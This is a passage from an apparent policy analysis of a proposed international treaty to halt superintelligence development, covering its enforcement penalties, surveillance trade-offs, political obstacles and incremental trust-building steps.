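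Those penalties are the weakest part of the design. Scher and colleagues propose diplomacy and sanctions first, then other means of disrupting a dangerous project. This might work against a small country, but it could start a war if used against the United States or China, which would lead the coalition and have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat of sabotage would deter both sides, but deterrence requires each side to detect the other's project in time and avoid attacking by mistake.

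Another objection is that the treaty would give governments too much power, a concern Dean Ball raised when he criticised the Statement on Superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that without a treaty, a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is coming soon, but if Cal Newport is right that nobody knows how to build it, the treaty would subject people to surveillance while giving them very little protection.

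Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and chips will be harder to find the longer governments wait. They think their plan would work technically if countries adopted it immediately, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They also list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI and the end of America's lead. The Trump administration would find losing that lead especially hard to accept, since it has made leadership the main purpose of its AI policy.

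They therefore suggest starting with small steps that build trust, as earlier arms-control agreements did. Some politicians already support such steps. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi have agreed that AI needs safety measures. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk, and that giving up on international policy too early is "a loser attitude".
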